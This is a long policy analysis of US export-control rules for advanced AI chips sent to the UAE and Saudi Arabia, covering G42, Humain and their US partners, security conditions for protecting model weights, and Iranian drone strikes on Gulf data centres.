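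Still, requiring several people to approve access is the kind of control that would address the worry about a lone administrator. G42 planned to have "foundational security protocols" in place within six months and to add simulated attacks and monitoring over the following six. It also promised independent audits, annual transparency reports and a governance board led by G42's chief responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson. The summary does not give the level of any particular model.

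All of this concerns G42's own models. The summary refers to the company's "frontier AI models", and The National (2025) reported that the safeguards would apply to G42 products released for outside use. The summary does not extend the security levels to models that OpenAI or Microsoft runs in a building G42 owns. G42 would also find it hard to assign such a model a level, because it would first have to test another company's system for dangerous abilities.

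The US developer's own policy would set the target instead. Anthropic's policy, in the version METR quoted in December 2025, requires the company to document how its models will meet its security standard even in a partner's data centre with different safeguards. To do that for a G42 data centre, a developer would need unpublished details of the RTE, including who holds administrator rights and what the logs record. G42 could supply them under a private contract. It could also apply its level 3 controls to other companies' weights. When BIS approved G42 as a recipient of licence-free chips in July 2026, the company promised to maintain "rigorous safeguards" but did not mention the RTE or the security levels.

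## The July 2026 rule: chips for the UAE without a licence

Under a BIS rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, the UAE government, G42, Core42 and eight US companies can receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence. The Commerce Department had licensed G42's first chips eight months earlier. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, does not mention model weights, set a security standard for data centres or require an American operator. It has probably also released recipients from the security conditions in their earlier licences. BIS issued the rule without a public comment period, as the export-control statute allows.

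### Country Group A:5 and the approved-entity list

BIS sorts countries into groups that help determine what companies can send them without a licence. Until July the UAE belonged to D:3, for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, for those that raise concerns about missile technology. The rule moved it to A:5, alongside NATO members and other close allies. Companies can send A:5 countries some military goods, satellites and sensitive industrial equipment under a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA).

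Taking the UAE out of D:4 would have lifted the chip licence requirement for almost every buyer in the country. Since May 2025 BIS had enforced that requirement only for certain country groups, including D:4, and for companies based in arms-embargoed countries or owned by entities there. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE by name and exempted only recipients on a new approved-entity list. It also limited STA to listed recipients, so an unlisted Emirati company gets neither the chip exemption nor STA.

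| Recipients | AI chips without a licence | Other goods under STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

The government's approval does not extend to state-owned companies or to agencies' contractors. The US companies' approval covers all their subsidiaries, but G42's entry lists only one, G42 Cloud Technology. Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds the data centres, is not on the list, so on a strict reading it could not take delivery of chips in its own name. This matters little if G42 or a US tenant takes delivery instead.

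The rule does not limit how many chips a listed recipient can import. It cites the May 2025 US-UAE framework but does not mention the reported allowance of 500,000 chips a year. It also does not tie G42's approval to particular sites, because BIS left the address column blank for G42 and Core42.

A shipment can go without a licence only if the company taking delivery and every end user are on the list. The rule does not specify whether a customer who rents the chips over the internet counts as an end user. If such customers do count, Amazon could use its licence-free chips in the UAE only to serve other listed companies and the Emirati government, which would make little sense for a public cloud. BIS probably meant "end user" to refer to the companies that hold the hardware. In that case, an unlisted US developer such as Anthropic could still run its models in the UAE on a listed company's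 chips.

BIS amended the same part of the regulations in November 2026, when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, and may have reworded the UAE exemption then.

### Four shipments

Suppose a supplier sells a rack of NVIDIA chips to OpenAI's subsidiary in the UAE. The supplier can ship the rack without a licence if it confirms that the subsidiary's parent is on the list, that nobody else will use the hardware, and that no other US restriction applies. The subsidiary can also import security equipment for the site, such as thermal imaging cameras, under STA.

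G42 can receive the same rack on the same terms until April 2027. But BIS did not approve G42 for STA, so G42 may need a licence for the thermal cameras, which would make some of the equipment for guarding a data centre harder to import than the chips inside it. For now, it makes no difference whether G42 or Oracle owns the chips for Stargate UAE, because both companies are on the list.

MGX, the Emirati investor that Sheikh Tahnoun also heads, still needs a licence. In the introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that this statement authorises nothing by itself. BIS would have to approve each application and could attach security conditions to the licence.

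An unlisted Emirati firm also needs a licence, and it has no promise of favourable review. It can instead ask BIS to add it to the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The review covers the firm's "compliance capabilities and track record". The Defense and Energy departments have no part in the decision under the rule. A firm that only wanted computing power could avoid the process by renting that power from Core42.

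### G42's deadline and its planned change of nationality

G42's and Core42's approvals expire automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, "absent subsequent notice by BIS". If they expire, suppliers will need a licence to ship racks to either company from 7 April.

The introduction to the rule says the two companies must apply to stay on the list if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by this deadline. The regulation itself contains only the date and the reference to a notice from BIS. BIS could therefore extend the approval of a company that was still Emirati, and G42 would still want a notice before relying on its approval even if it had become American. An application can take 30 days, so G42 would need to apply by early March to be confident of avoiding a gap.

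The rule does not require G42 to return or switch off chips it has already received. This gives the company a reason to import as many as it can house before April. After that, who owns Stargate UAE's chips would matter again, because Oracle could keep importing them freely and G42 could not.

Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define "become U.S. companies". The phrase could mean incorporating in the United States, moving the headquarters there or selling most of the shares to Americans. UAE officials had the sale of shares in mind, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Jerusalem Post. People familiar with the discussions told the Journal that G42 planned to become a US company owned mainly by US investors. G42 did not mention any such plan in its statement welcoming the rule.

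In early September Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. TNW's summary of the report, *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, adds that another option was a new US-based company and that G42 had made no final decision. G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions. Its existing American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, do not control it. AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital* refers to separate talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors, which Bloomberg had reported two days earlier. No sale or move to the United States appears to have followed by early December 2026.

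Becoming an American company could make G42 easier to oversee. US regulators and courts would have more power over it, and Just Security expects the US government to gain a better view of its operations. But if G42 only moved its registration to Delaware, the same administrators would still hold the same passwords in Abu Dhabi, under Emirati law. The move might satisfy a requirement for an American operator, although nobody new would control the servers.

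A majority owner with its own security staff and the power to replace G42's management could make a real difference. The rule does not require this, and the reports of the talks do not mention who would control the data centres.

### Weights, security standards and operators

The rule's lists of control numbers cover chips, servers and related software and technology. They do not include 4E091, the Diffusion Rule's number for model weights, which was still in the regulations at the time but not enforced. The July rule therefore did not change the law on weights, though it did allow more hardware to run them on.

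BIS wrote that the UAE and the United States had long worked together on the UAE's "technology protection measures", but it did not list any of those measures. The rule does not refer to G42's Regulated Technology Environment or to a US standard such as FedRAMP High. Listed recipients do not have to hire an assessor or limit outgoing data. A new applicant must satisfy officials about its compliance record, but BIS published no assessment of the companies it listed at the start.

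The rule also does not require a US operator. BIS approved recipients by identity, regardless of who will run the machines. The UAE's defence ministry could import chips and operate them with its own staff, and G42 could do the same until April 2027. This departs from Lutnick's promise in May 2025 that American companies would operate the campus. OpenAI and Oracle may still operate Stargate UAE under their contracts, but G42 no longer needs an American operator to get chips.

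A broader standard was not imminent. According to Morgan Lewis, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on 14 July that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule and would focus on other rules.

### Duties that remain

Approval does not override part 744 of the export regulations, which requires licences for certain users and uses of an item whatever its destination. Core42, for example, would need a licence to pass chips to a company on BIS's Entity List, even if it had received them without one. A separate ban, General Prohibition 10, forbids a company from dealing with an item when it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that someone has broken the export rules with it or is about to. A supplier that learned of a diverted shipment could not simply keep servicing the chips.

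Chips shipped without a licence also remain under US jurisdiction. The exemption covers shipments to and within the UAE, so G42 could not use it to send chips to a data centre in another country. Exporters must keep records, generally for five years, and Egan and colleagues advise them to continue full checks on restricted parties, end uses and sanctions.

The parties to a shipment under STA must complete additional certifications and notifications. The rule does not require these for AI chips sent to listed recipients, because those shipments are exempt from the licence requirement and do not have to use STA. Shipping AI chips to these recipients may therefore involve less paperwork than shipping them cameras under STA.

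The remaining duties mostly concern whom a company may deal with and what it may let them do. They do not require the company to encrypt weight files, restrict administrators or report a break-in. If a hacker copied a US developer's model from G42's servers, G42 would not necessarily have broken any of these duties.

### Conditions on chips already delivered

Microsoft and G42 had both received chips under licences with unpublished conditions. Under section 750.7(i), a general provision of the export regulations, most of these conditions appear to have lapsed on 10 July.

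Under the text published by BIS, once items can be exported without a licence, exporters and foreign recipients "are no longer bound" by conditions that existed only because a licence was required. For example, a duty to send BIS quarterly reports would lapse, but a ban on supplying an Entity List company would remain because part 744 imposes it regardless of the licence. The government can still punish earlier violations.

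The provision also appears to cover chips already running in a data centre. BIS's *SNAP-R FAQs* explains that when BIS lifts a control, the old conditions on validated end users (vetted companies that could receive goods without individual licences) stop applying to both new shipments and the "ongoing use" of items they already have. G42's older chips would then be subject to no more conditions than chips that arrived in August.

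G42 has the stronger argument, because section 750.7(i) refers to whether the items "can be exported or reexported without a license", and those going to G42 now can. A lawyer for the government could object that BIS did not lift the licence requirement for everyone, since an unlisted Emirati firm still needs a licence for the same chips. The FAQ covers changes to the control list, whereas the July rule exempted particular recipients. BIS has not publicly applied the provision to G42's chips.

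The rule does not affect private contracts. Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 still binds both companies, and a US developer can demand any protection it wants before sending its weights to a G42 building. The two governments' unpublished agreement may also contain security terms. But outsiders cannot learn from any of these which of the November 2025 requirements G42 still follows.

Exporters had a commercial reason to stop operating under the old licence terms. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advised them to check promptly whether licensed shipments and pending applications could move to a licence exception. G42 has a reason to keep its security system running, because BIS may examine its record when its approval comes up for renewal. The eight US companies have less incentive to do so, because their approvals have no expiry date. Morgan Lewis thinks the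 compliance systems that UAE companies built for earlier licences will shape what the US government expects of others.

If G42's approval lapses in April, the regulation has no provision to revive the old conditions. BIS could write new conditions into any later licence, but they would not automatically cover chips that had arrived in the meantime.

### The government's case and its critics

BIS gave mainly military and commercial reasons for the rule. The United States had made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and the UAE supported Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Emirati investment in the United States exceeds $1 trillion. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS's press release for the rule, adds that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

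On security, BIS relied on the UAE's own export controls, describing the country as "a regional leader". BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities against smuggling. These measures address chip diversion, since an officer can visit a warehouse and customs staff can stop a crate, but they do little to prevent someone from copying model weights.

The UAE's trade record is also open to dispute. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE would be the only A:5 country outside the multilateral regimes through which governments coordinate export controls. The UAE Embassy compares the country's promotion to that of India, which also became a Major Defense Partner before joining A:5. But India belongs to some of those regimes, so the comparison supports the military argument better than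 the export-control argument.

Career staff at the Commerce Department had warned against the change, according to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*, which cited three former officials who knew of the staff reports and two other people familiar with the matter. A former department official told Freifeld that the administration would no longer have room for internal debate over companies such as G42. Suppliers would welcome the certainty, but officials who doubt a site's defences can no longer use a licence application to object. BIS expected about 50 fewer applications a year across all the affected goods.

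The Just Security article made the most direct criticism on weights. It argued that the US government now has less visibility, legal authority and room to act in the Gulf, which may make weights harder to protect from cyber theft. Limits on Chinese customers' remote access to UAE data centres had also come from export licences and, according to the article, no longer applied. The article identified no new Emirati security commitment in return, and no visible concession on relations with China or Russia.

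Their point about remote access was strong in July, because Microsoft's licence reportedly included limits on it. If the November 2026 rule on remote rental applies to approved UAE recipients, it has restored part of what the July rule removed.

The loss to weight security is harder to measure. None of the reported licence conditions covered storing or encrypting weights, so the rule may not have removed any direct protections. But officials lost the power to add such conditions when approving more chips, which would have been useful as the Gulf sites grew. They also lost reports that might have revealed a weakness. US cloud companies still have strong reasons of their own to protect valuable models, but a developer using G42's servers must now rely more on its contract.

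In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reported after the Aspen Security Forum that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, took the opposite view and called some of the commentary on the decision "inaccurate". G42's promise of safeguards is voluntary, so it gives BIS much less to enforce than a licence condition would.

### Questions from Congress

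Democrats had opposed the chip sales before the rule. In February 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a resolution condemning the sales and asked for a vote, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026). On 5 August she sent Lutnick a letter with seven questions (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Among other things, she asked what analysis the department had done of the UAE's history as a transit point for technology bound for China and Iran, and of the risk that Chinese military or intelligence bodies could use G42's chips.

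Warren's letter also cites a Wall Street Journal report about intercepted communications. The report said the United States had learned that China aimed to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms. That allegation bears more directly on weight theft than most of the public debate about chips does. However, the letter overstates the rule when it says G42 gains licence-free access to "other sensitive U.S. technology", because G42's approval covers only advanced computing items.

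Two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, wrote to Lutnick on 19 August. In the letter from Kamlager-Dove's office, they asked whether the State, Energy and Defense departments had agreed to the change, and what the UAE had done to show that it no longer posed a diversion risk. They also asked whether Lutnick had discussed export policy towards the UAE with President Trump's family or with World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. Kessler had testified in July that he had not taken part in any such conversations, but he did not say whether Lutnick had. The two members asked for a reply by 2 September.

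Neither letter asks how G42 or the US companies will protect model weights, or whether the security conditions in their earlier licences still apply.

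## Saudi Arabia: Humain and its US partners

The July 2026 rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, so suppliers still need a licence to send advanced AI chips there. Humain, the kingdom's AI company, has signed agreements with NVIDIA, AMD, Cisco, Amazon and xAI since its launch in May 2025. The xAI agreement matters most for weight security because xAI develops its own frontier model, Grok, and the partners plan to use chips in Saudi Arabia to help train future versions.

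| Agreement | Building | Computers | Models | Public security terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Humain, as far as is known | Humain | Saudi models, customers' models and Grok | Licence conditions, unpublished |
| AMD and Cisco | Joint venture with Humain; owner unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Luma AI's at the first site | None |
| Amazon | Owner undisclosed | Amazon | Models sold through Amazon's Bedrock service | A general assurance |
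| xAI | Owner undisclosed; Humain brings design and construction | Unclear | Grok | None |

Humain wants 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). All the data centres in Saudi Arabia together had 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, about a quarter of Humain's 2030 target.

### NVIDIA and the sites Humain runs itself

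NVIDIA (2025) announced its agreement with Humain on 13 May 2025. Humain would build data centres with up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years and fill them with several hundred thousand NVIDIA chips, starting with a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300s. NVIDIA promised "secure" infrastructure but did not define the term in the announcement. Chavez expected Humain to own and operate all the computing equipment, and noted that Saudi officials described the first 18,000 chips as a sovereign asset for training national models.

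Six months later, in a November release about NVIDIA, Humain (2025) named xAI as its partner in launching the same 18,000-chip cluster, which would support the training of future Grok models. The cluster, which officials had presented as a national asset, might therefore also hold an American company's weights. The companies have not explained whether the Saudi and American work would share storage or administrators.

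Humain's NVIDIA cloud is now running, and its users include the Saudi Ministry of Commerce. Middle East AI News reports that Humain plans to expand it to about 35 megawatts by mid-2027. At 140 kilowatts per 72-chip system, that would power roughly 18,000 GB300s, about the size of the first phase announced in May 2025. In October 2026, Humain and NVIDIA added plans for another 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

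### AMD, Cisco and Luma AI

The chipmaker AMD agreed in May 2025 to provide 500 megawatts of computing capacity over five years, which The National (2025) described as a $10 billion investment. By November the plan had become a joint venture of AMD, Cisco and Humain. Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* gives the venture's starting size as 100 megawatts and its planned size as 1 gigawatt.

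The first customer is Luma AI, a startup that makes video models. EnterpriseAM reports that AMD will supply MI450 chips for the Luma site and Cisco will supply the networking equipment. Humain led a $900 million funding round for Luma, which agreed to be the main customer for a planned 2-gigawatt cluster called Project Halo. If Luma serves its models from these sites, their weights will be in Saudi Arabia.

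Humain may use its money to attract other developers in the same way. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said that its planned $10 billion venture fund will invest only in companies that commit to using Saudi data centres for some of their computing or to employing people in the country. A startup that needs the money would have a reason to put its model in Saudi Arabia before working out how to protect it there. It would also find it awkward to complain about security at a site owned by one of its largest shareholders.

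In August 2026 AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that a system of AMD's MI355X chips, connected by Cisco equipment, was already serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Chips of this class also need an export licence. The Commerce Department expressed Humain's November 2025 allowance as an equivalent number of GB300s, so it could cover AMD chips, but it is not public whether the MI355Xs count towards that allowance or came under another licence.

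### Amazon's AI Zone in Riyadh

Amazon's project is the closest Saudi equivalent to the arrangement that the Commerce Department promised for Abu Dhabi, because an American company will run the computers. In May 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, and Humain announced that they would invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone". In November, Amazon (2025) said the zone would have up to 150,000 AI chips in a Riyadh data centre, a mixture of NVIDIA GB300s and Amazon's own Trainium chips, but Humain's release from the same day describes all 150,000 as NVIDIA chips.

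AWS will use its own servers and software, Chavez writes, but the companies have not disclosed who owns the building or employs the people who maintain it. In its announcement, Amazon promises the "security, scale, and reliability" that customers need but names no standard. AWS has long experience keeping customers' data separate, so the lack of published terms is less worrying here than at a site run by a company founded in 2025.

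Customers will use AI models through Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers models from several developers. Amazon stresses that Bedrock's users do not have to choose or manage the machines it runs on. A Saudi bank could therefore send a question to Bedrock in Riyadh and receive an answer from a model running in another country, so offering a model in the AI Zone does not prove that its weights are there.

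Humain will also resell AWS services. If it signs up the customers, it may also do some of the know-your-customer checks, and Amazon would then depend on Humain to notice a front for a Chinese company. This matters more for misuse and remote rental than for theft, since a reseller does not need administrator access to the servers.

AWS is also building an ordinary $5.3 billion cloud region in Saudi Arabia. In August, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported that an AWS cloud project in the kingdom was ready to launch in 2026. This was probably the cloud region, which was due to open that year, rather than the AI Zone.

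### xAI and Grok

xAI and Humain signed a framework agreement on 19 November 2025 at an investment forum in Washington. Humain (2025) announced that they would jointly develop a network of data centres in the kingdom, including one of more than 500 megawatts, and deploy Grok across the country. It would be xAI's first large computing site outside the United States.

Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, told the forum that the first phase would have 50 megawatts, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). This phase is probably the 18,000-chip cluster from the NVIDIA agreement, because 18,000 GB300s would need about 51 megawatts at Just Security's rate of 100 megawatts for 35,000. The unnamed US customer in the October 2026 expansion also wants 50 megawatts, but that alone is not enough to identify it as xAI.

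The announcements do not make clear who will operate the computers. Humain's release on the agreement credits Humain with "infrastructure design, construction, and operations" and xAI with expertise in frontier AI and in getting the most out of large clusters. Taken literally, this means Humain would run the site. But Humain's NVIDIA release describes the project as an expansion of xAI's own superclusters, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that xAI planned to develop the site with Humain. A framework agreement normally leaves such details to later contracts.

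The hosting arrangement would determine how many Humain employees could reach Grok's weights. If xAI leased a hall and brought its own servers and staff, Humain's technicians would have physical access at most, much like G42's at Microsoft's sites. If xAI rented chips that Humain owned and administered, Humain's administrators could copy the weights unless xAI used confidential computing. If the Saudi government insisted that a Saudi company host Grok for its ministries, Humain might hold its own working copy of the weights.

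Deploying Grok nationwide does not require any of this. Humain plans to build Grok into Humain One, its platform for AI agents, and to offer it to government bodies and companies. The platform could send each request to a server that xAI controls and get text back. The release calls the result a "unified national AI layer", which indicates how widely the kingdom wants to use Grok but not where the model will run.

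Training a model in Saudi Arabia would expose more than serving a finished one would. A training run regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights so far, along with the data needed to restart after a fault. Each checkpoint is worth stealing. Checkpoints can be several times the size of the finished weights, and engineers in the United States may need to download some of them, so a tight cap on outgoing data that works for serving a chatbot would interfere with training. The site would also hold training code and perhaps training data, which could show a thief how xAI builds its models.

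The AI Diffusion Rule distinguished between serving covered models and training them. No US rule now bars xAI from training Grok in Saudi Arabia, though the licence for the chips might.

The first cluster looks better suited to serving models than to training them. According to the release, xAI's Colossus supercomputer in the United States already had 200,000 chips, more than ten times as many as the Saudi cluster, although the Saudi chips would be newer. Just Security reports that even before the war with Iran, Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applications over training new models. Humain's NVIDIA release calls the cluster a "critical inference outpost" but also says it would support training.

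Humain's announcement of the xAI agreement mentions low cost three times but never mentions security. This is weak evidence that the contract lacks security provisions, because press releases seldom describe a site's defences and xAI has a commercial interest in protecting Grok. But a host that competes on price has an incentive to spend less on guards, separate storage and outside audits unless its tenant or BIS requires them.

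### The November 2025 partnership and the chip licence

The US and Saudi governments announced an AI agreement during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a memorandum that gives the kingdom access to leading American AI systems and protects US technology from "foreign influence". Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025) reports that when a reporter asked for details, the White House said no more were available.

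The next day, 19 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. This may be the same agreement under another name. Their *Joint Statement* (2025) lists the supply of advanced chips, the building of AI infrastructure and investment between the two countries. It mentions deepening "shared security commitments" but does not name any. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025), which draws on the Saudi state news agency, adds no terms on who may operate a data centre or how to protect weights.

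The Saudi documents mention protection only as a result of the agreement and specify no action the kingdom must take. Six months earlier, the UAE had publicly promised a little more, including changes to its own security regulations.

On the day of the signing, the Commerce Department approved Humain's purchase of the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, under the same unpublished security and reporting conditions as G42's. Humain announced the same day that it would deploy up to 600,000 NVIDIA chips over three years. The approval covers just under 6% of that number.

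The two figures are not directly comparable, however, because Humain's 600,000 includes chips for data centres in the United States, which need no export licence, and the company did not give the split. It is also unclear whether the total includes the chips that AWS would manage. The AI Zone alone could use more than four times Humain's allowance, so AWS would presumably need licences of its own. Humain's plans therefore depend on many more approvals, but the exact number cannot be worked out from these figures.

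Just Security reports that Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025 and that some government services were reportedly using them. The UAE's ambassador did not confirm G42's first batch until May. The total delivered to Humain is not public.

### No public US-operator requirement

No published Saudi or US document requires an American company to operate data centres in Saudi Arabia. For the UAE, the closest thing to such a requirement was Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's promise that American companies would run the Abu Dhabi campus. The White House fact sheet, the joint statement and the Commerce Department's approval contain nothing similar for Saudi Arabia. An unpublished licence or the text of the partnership could still include such a requirement, but the department approved chips for Humain knowing that the company planned to operate its NVIDIA sites itself.

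Humain is also bringing in tenants from outside the United States. In October 2026, the Dutch cloud company Nebius signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts at a planned 360-megawatt campus in Neom, a development on the Red Sea coast. Operations are expected to begin in phases from late 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). At the Abu Dhabi campus, the Commerce Department reserved capacity for large US cloud companies and "approved" providers, so Nebius would have needed approval there. The Arab News article doesn't mention an approval step at Neom.

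Without a US operator, the kingdom's partners rely first on export licences. In August 2025 Amin told reporters that Humain's chip purchases depended on "the governance and the protocols and the approval of the US government", according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). Writing a month before the approval, Chavez expected licences for Saudi Arabia to bar Chinese technology and Chinese personnel, and to require logs, audits and US inspections. The actual terms remain secret, but logs and inspections could help protect weights if they covered the storage systems and network links as well as the chips.

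Humain has also reportedly promised not to buy equipment from Huawei. Keeping Huawei's switches out of a server hall removes one possible route for Chinese spies, but the promise binds only Humain and is easy to reverse unless a licence repeats it. The kingdom is less strict about Chinese technology elsewhere. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, announced in February 2025 that it was running the Chinese model DeepSeek in a data centre in Dammam. This suggests that the kingdom has not cut ties with China as fully as G42 says it has, though running an open Chinese model does not in itself endanger American weights on other machines.

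Each partner's contract could contain the strongest protections, such as a right to audit or to choose the guards, but no company has described such terms. Chavez found no public security framework for the AWS or NVIDIA project comparable to the one between Microsoft and G42.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre in one country whose contents come under another country's law. Estonia, for example, keeps backups of state records in one in Luxembourg. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's technology regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, proposed a much wider version for AI when it published a draft Global AI Hub Law for public comment. The draft describes a hub for a foreign government's own use, a hub that a company runs under a foreign country's law, and a lighter arrangement in which a customer's data falls under foreign law but the data centre stays under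 Saudi law.

The draft was still a proposal in late 2025, and whether it has since become law is unconfirmed. Published statements on the US-Saudi partnership do not mention data embassies.

Such a law could help a US developer resist an open demand from a Saudi ministry or court to hand over a model, because the company could answer that American law governed the files. The law would not stop a bribed technician or a secret intelligence operation, since neither depends on a court order. It would also leave US export controls unchanged, because they depend on where the chips are, and a server in Riyadh is abroad whichever country's law applies to its contents.

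### Export controls since July 2026

Saudi Arabia remains in Country Group D:4, one of the two groups of concern that the UAE left in July. In September 2026 Mohammed Soliman, by then at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Hancock that the country "does not have that A:5 designation yet", and no upgrade appears to have followed by early December. Soliman thinks Humain is looking for outside investors partly to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". Humain hopes to sell shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029, and Bloomberg reported that it was also seeking $2.5 billion for data centres.

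The interim final rule of 19 November 2026 gave the licence requirement a firmer legal basis. Morrison Foerster writes that it restores the earlier requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include Saudi Arabia.

The requirement seems to apply to American companies in the kingdom as well. The rule exempts US-headquartered buyers in five newly restricted countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, if the exporter reports the shipments, but the exemption does not appear to extend to D:4 countries. AWS would then need a licence to send chips to Riyadh, though it can send the same chips to Abu Dhabi without one. BIS thus has licensing authority over chips for both the AI Zone and the xAI site, and could attach conditions on weight storage to the licences.

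The November rule also affects whom Humain can serve. BIS had held since 2009 that the export rules did not cover computing power provided over the internet, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule requires a licence for data centres that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, starting at the equivalent of roughly 760 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips. If Humain was already renting out more than that to such companies, it has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. A smaller Chinese tenant could stay under the limit, though Humain's own licence may well exclude it.

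### Whether Saudi terms are weaker or stronger

Much less is public about Humain's security than about G42's. Public descriptions of Humain's sites offer only general words such as "secure" and "rigorous". G42 has described its Regulated Technology Environment, published its own security levels for weights and shown American researchers round a data centre, and Microsoft has explained parts of its contract. These accounts are incomplete and mostly come from companies with a stake in the deals, but they give a developer specific points to ask about.

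The Saudi government may also be a threat to the weights. The crown prince chairs Humain, so the company is not independent of officials who might want access to a server. Saudi agents have recruited insiders at a US technology company before. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of the kingdom, after he had passed on information about users. That case involved personal data, but a technician with access to model weights would be a similar target. A US operator that chose and supervised its own staff would reduce this risk, but nobody has clearly promised such an operator outside the AI Zone.

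The counterargument is that the US government still has legal power over Humain's chips. Humain's licence conditions remain in force, whereas G42's have probably lapsed, and Humain must apply again for every chip beyond its allowance. At a review, officials can ask what has gone wrong, demand better logs or reject the application. In Saudi Arabia, Washington has therefore kept the oversight that, according to Just Security, it gave up in the UAE. The scale of Humain's plans also gives US officials leverage. In November 2025 the crown prince spoke of spending about $50 billion on chips in the short term.

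This advantage may be going unused. Nothing public shows that BIS has asked Humain to protect model weights, and the reported conditions on earlier Gulf licences covered chips and customers. The administration also had commercial and diplomatic aims in approving the sales. Humain is currently under tighter US control than G42, but developers have less evidence that they can trust Humain with a model.

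The advantage may not last either. Just Security doubts that Washington can keep favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel, and expects both countries to seek the same treatment. If BIS moved Saudi Arabia to A:5 on the same terms as the UAE, the regulation that appears to have released G42 from its old licence conditions would probably release Humain too.

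## Iranian attacks and the physical protection of the sites

The security terms in the Gulf deals mostly address smugglers, spies and barred customers. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran later threatened Stargate UAE by name, and by September the UAE was reconsidering whether to put the whole 5-gigawatt campus in one place. Iran does not appear to have attacked the campus by early December.

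### Strikes and threats from March to July 2026

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reported that drones had "directly struck" the two UAE sites and that another had landed near the one in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that the strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and that firefighting caused water damage in some places. Several large UAE banks reported disruptions. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre standards body, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

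Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosts US military work there. AWS declined to comment. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence functions. It is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any of that work. An air force contractor told DefenseScoop that classified government work stays in US-only facilities. But if Iran treats a model's military use as a reason to attack, hosting that model in Abu Dhabi could make a site a target even if the military runs its own copy elsewhere.

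At the end of March the Guards named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets. They also advised the companies' employees to leave their workplaces, IBTimes India (2026) reported. *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (w.media, 2026) reports that the list included G42, Oracle, NVIDIA and Cisco. These are four of the six partners in Stargate UAE. A day later another strike damaged Amazon's cloud operations in Bahrain, according to a Financial Times source cited in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026).

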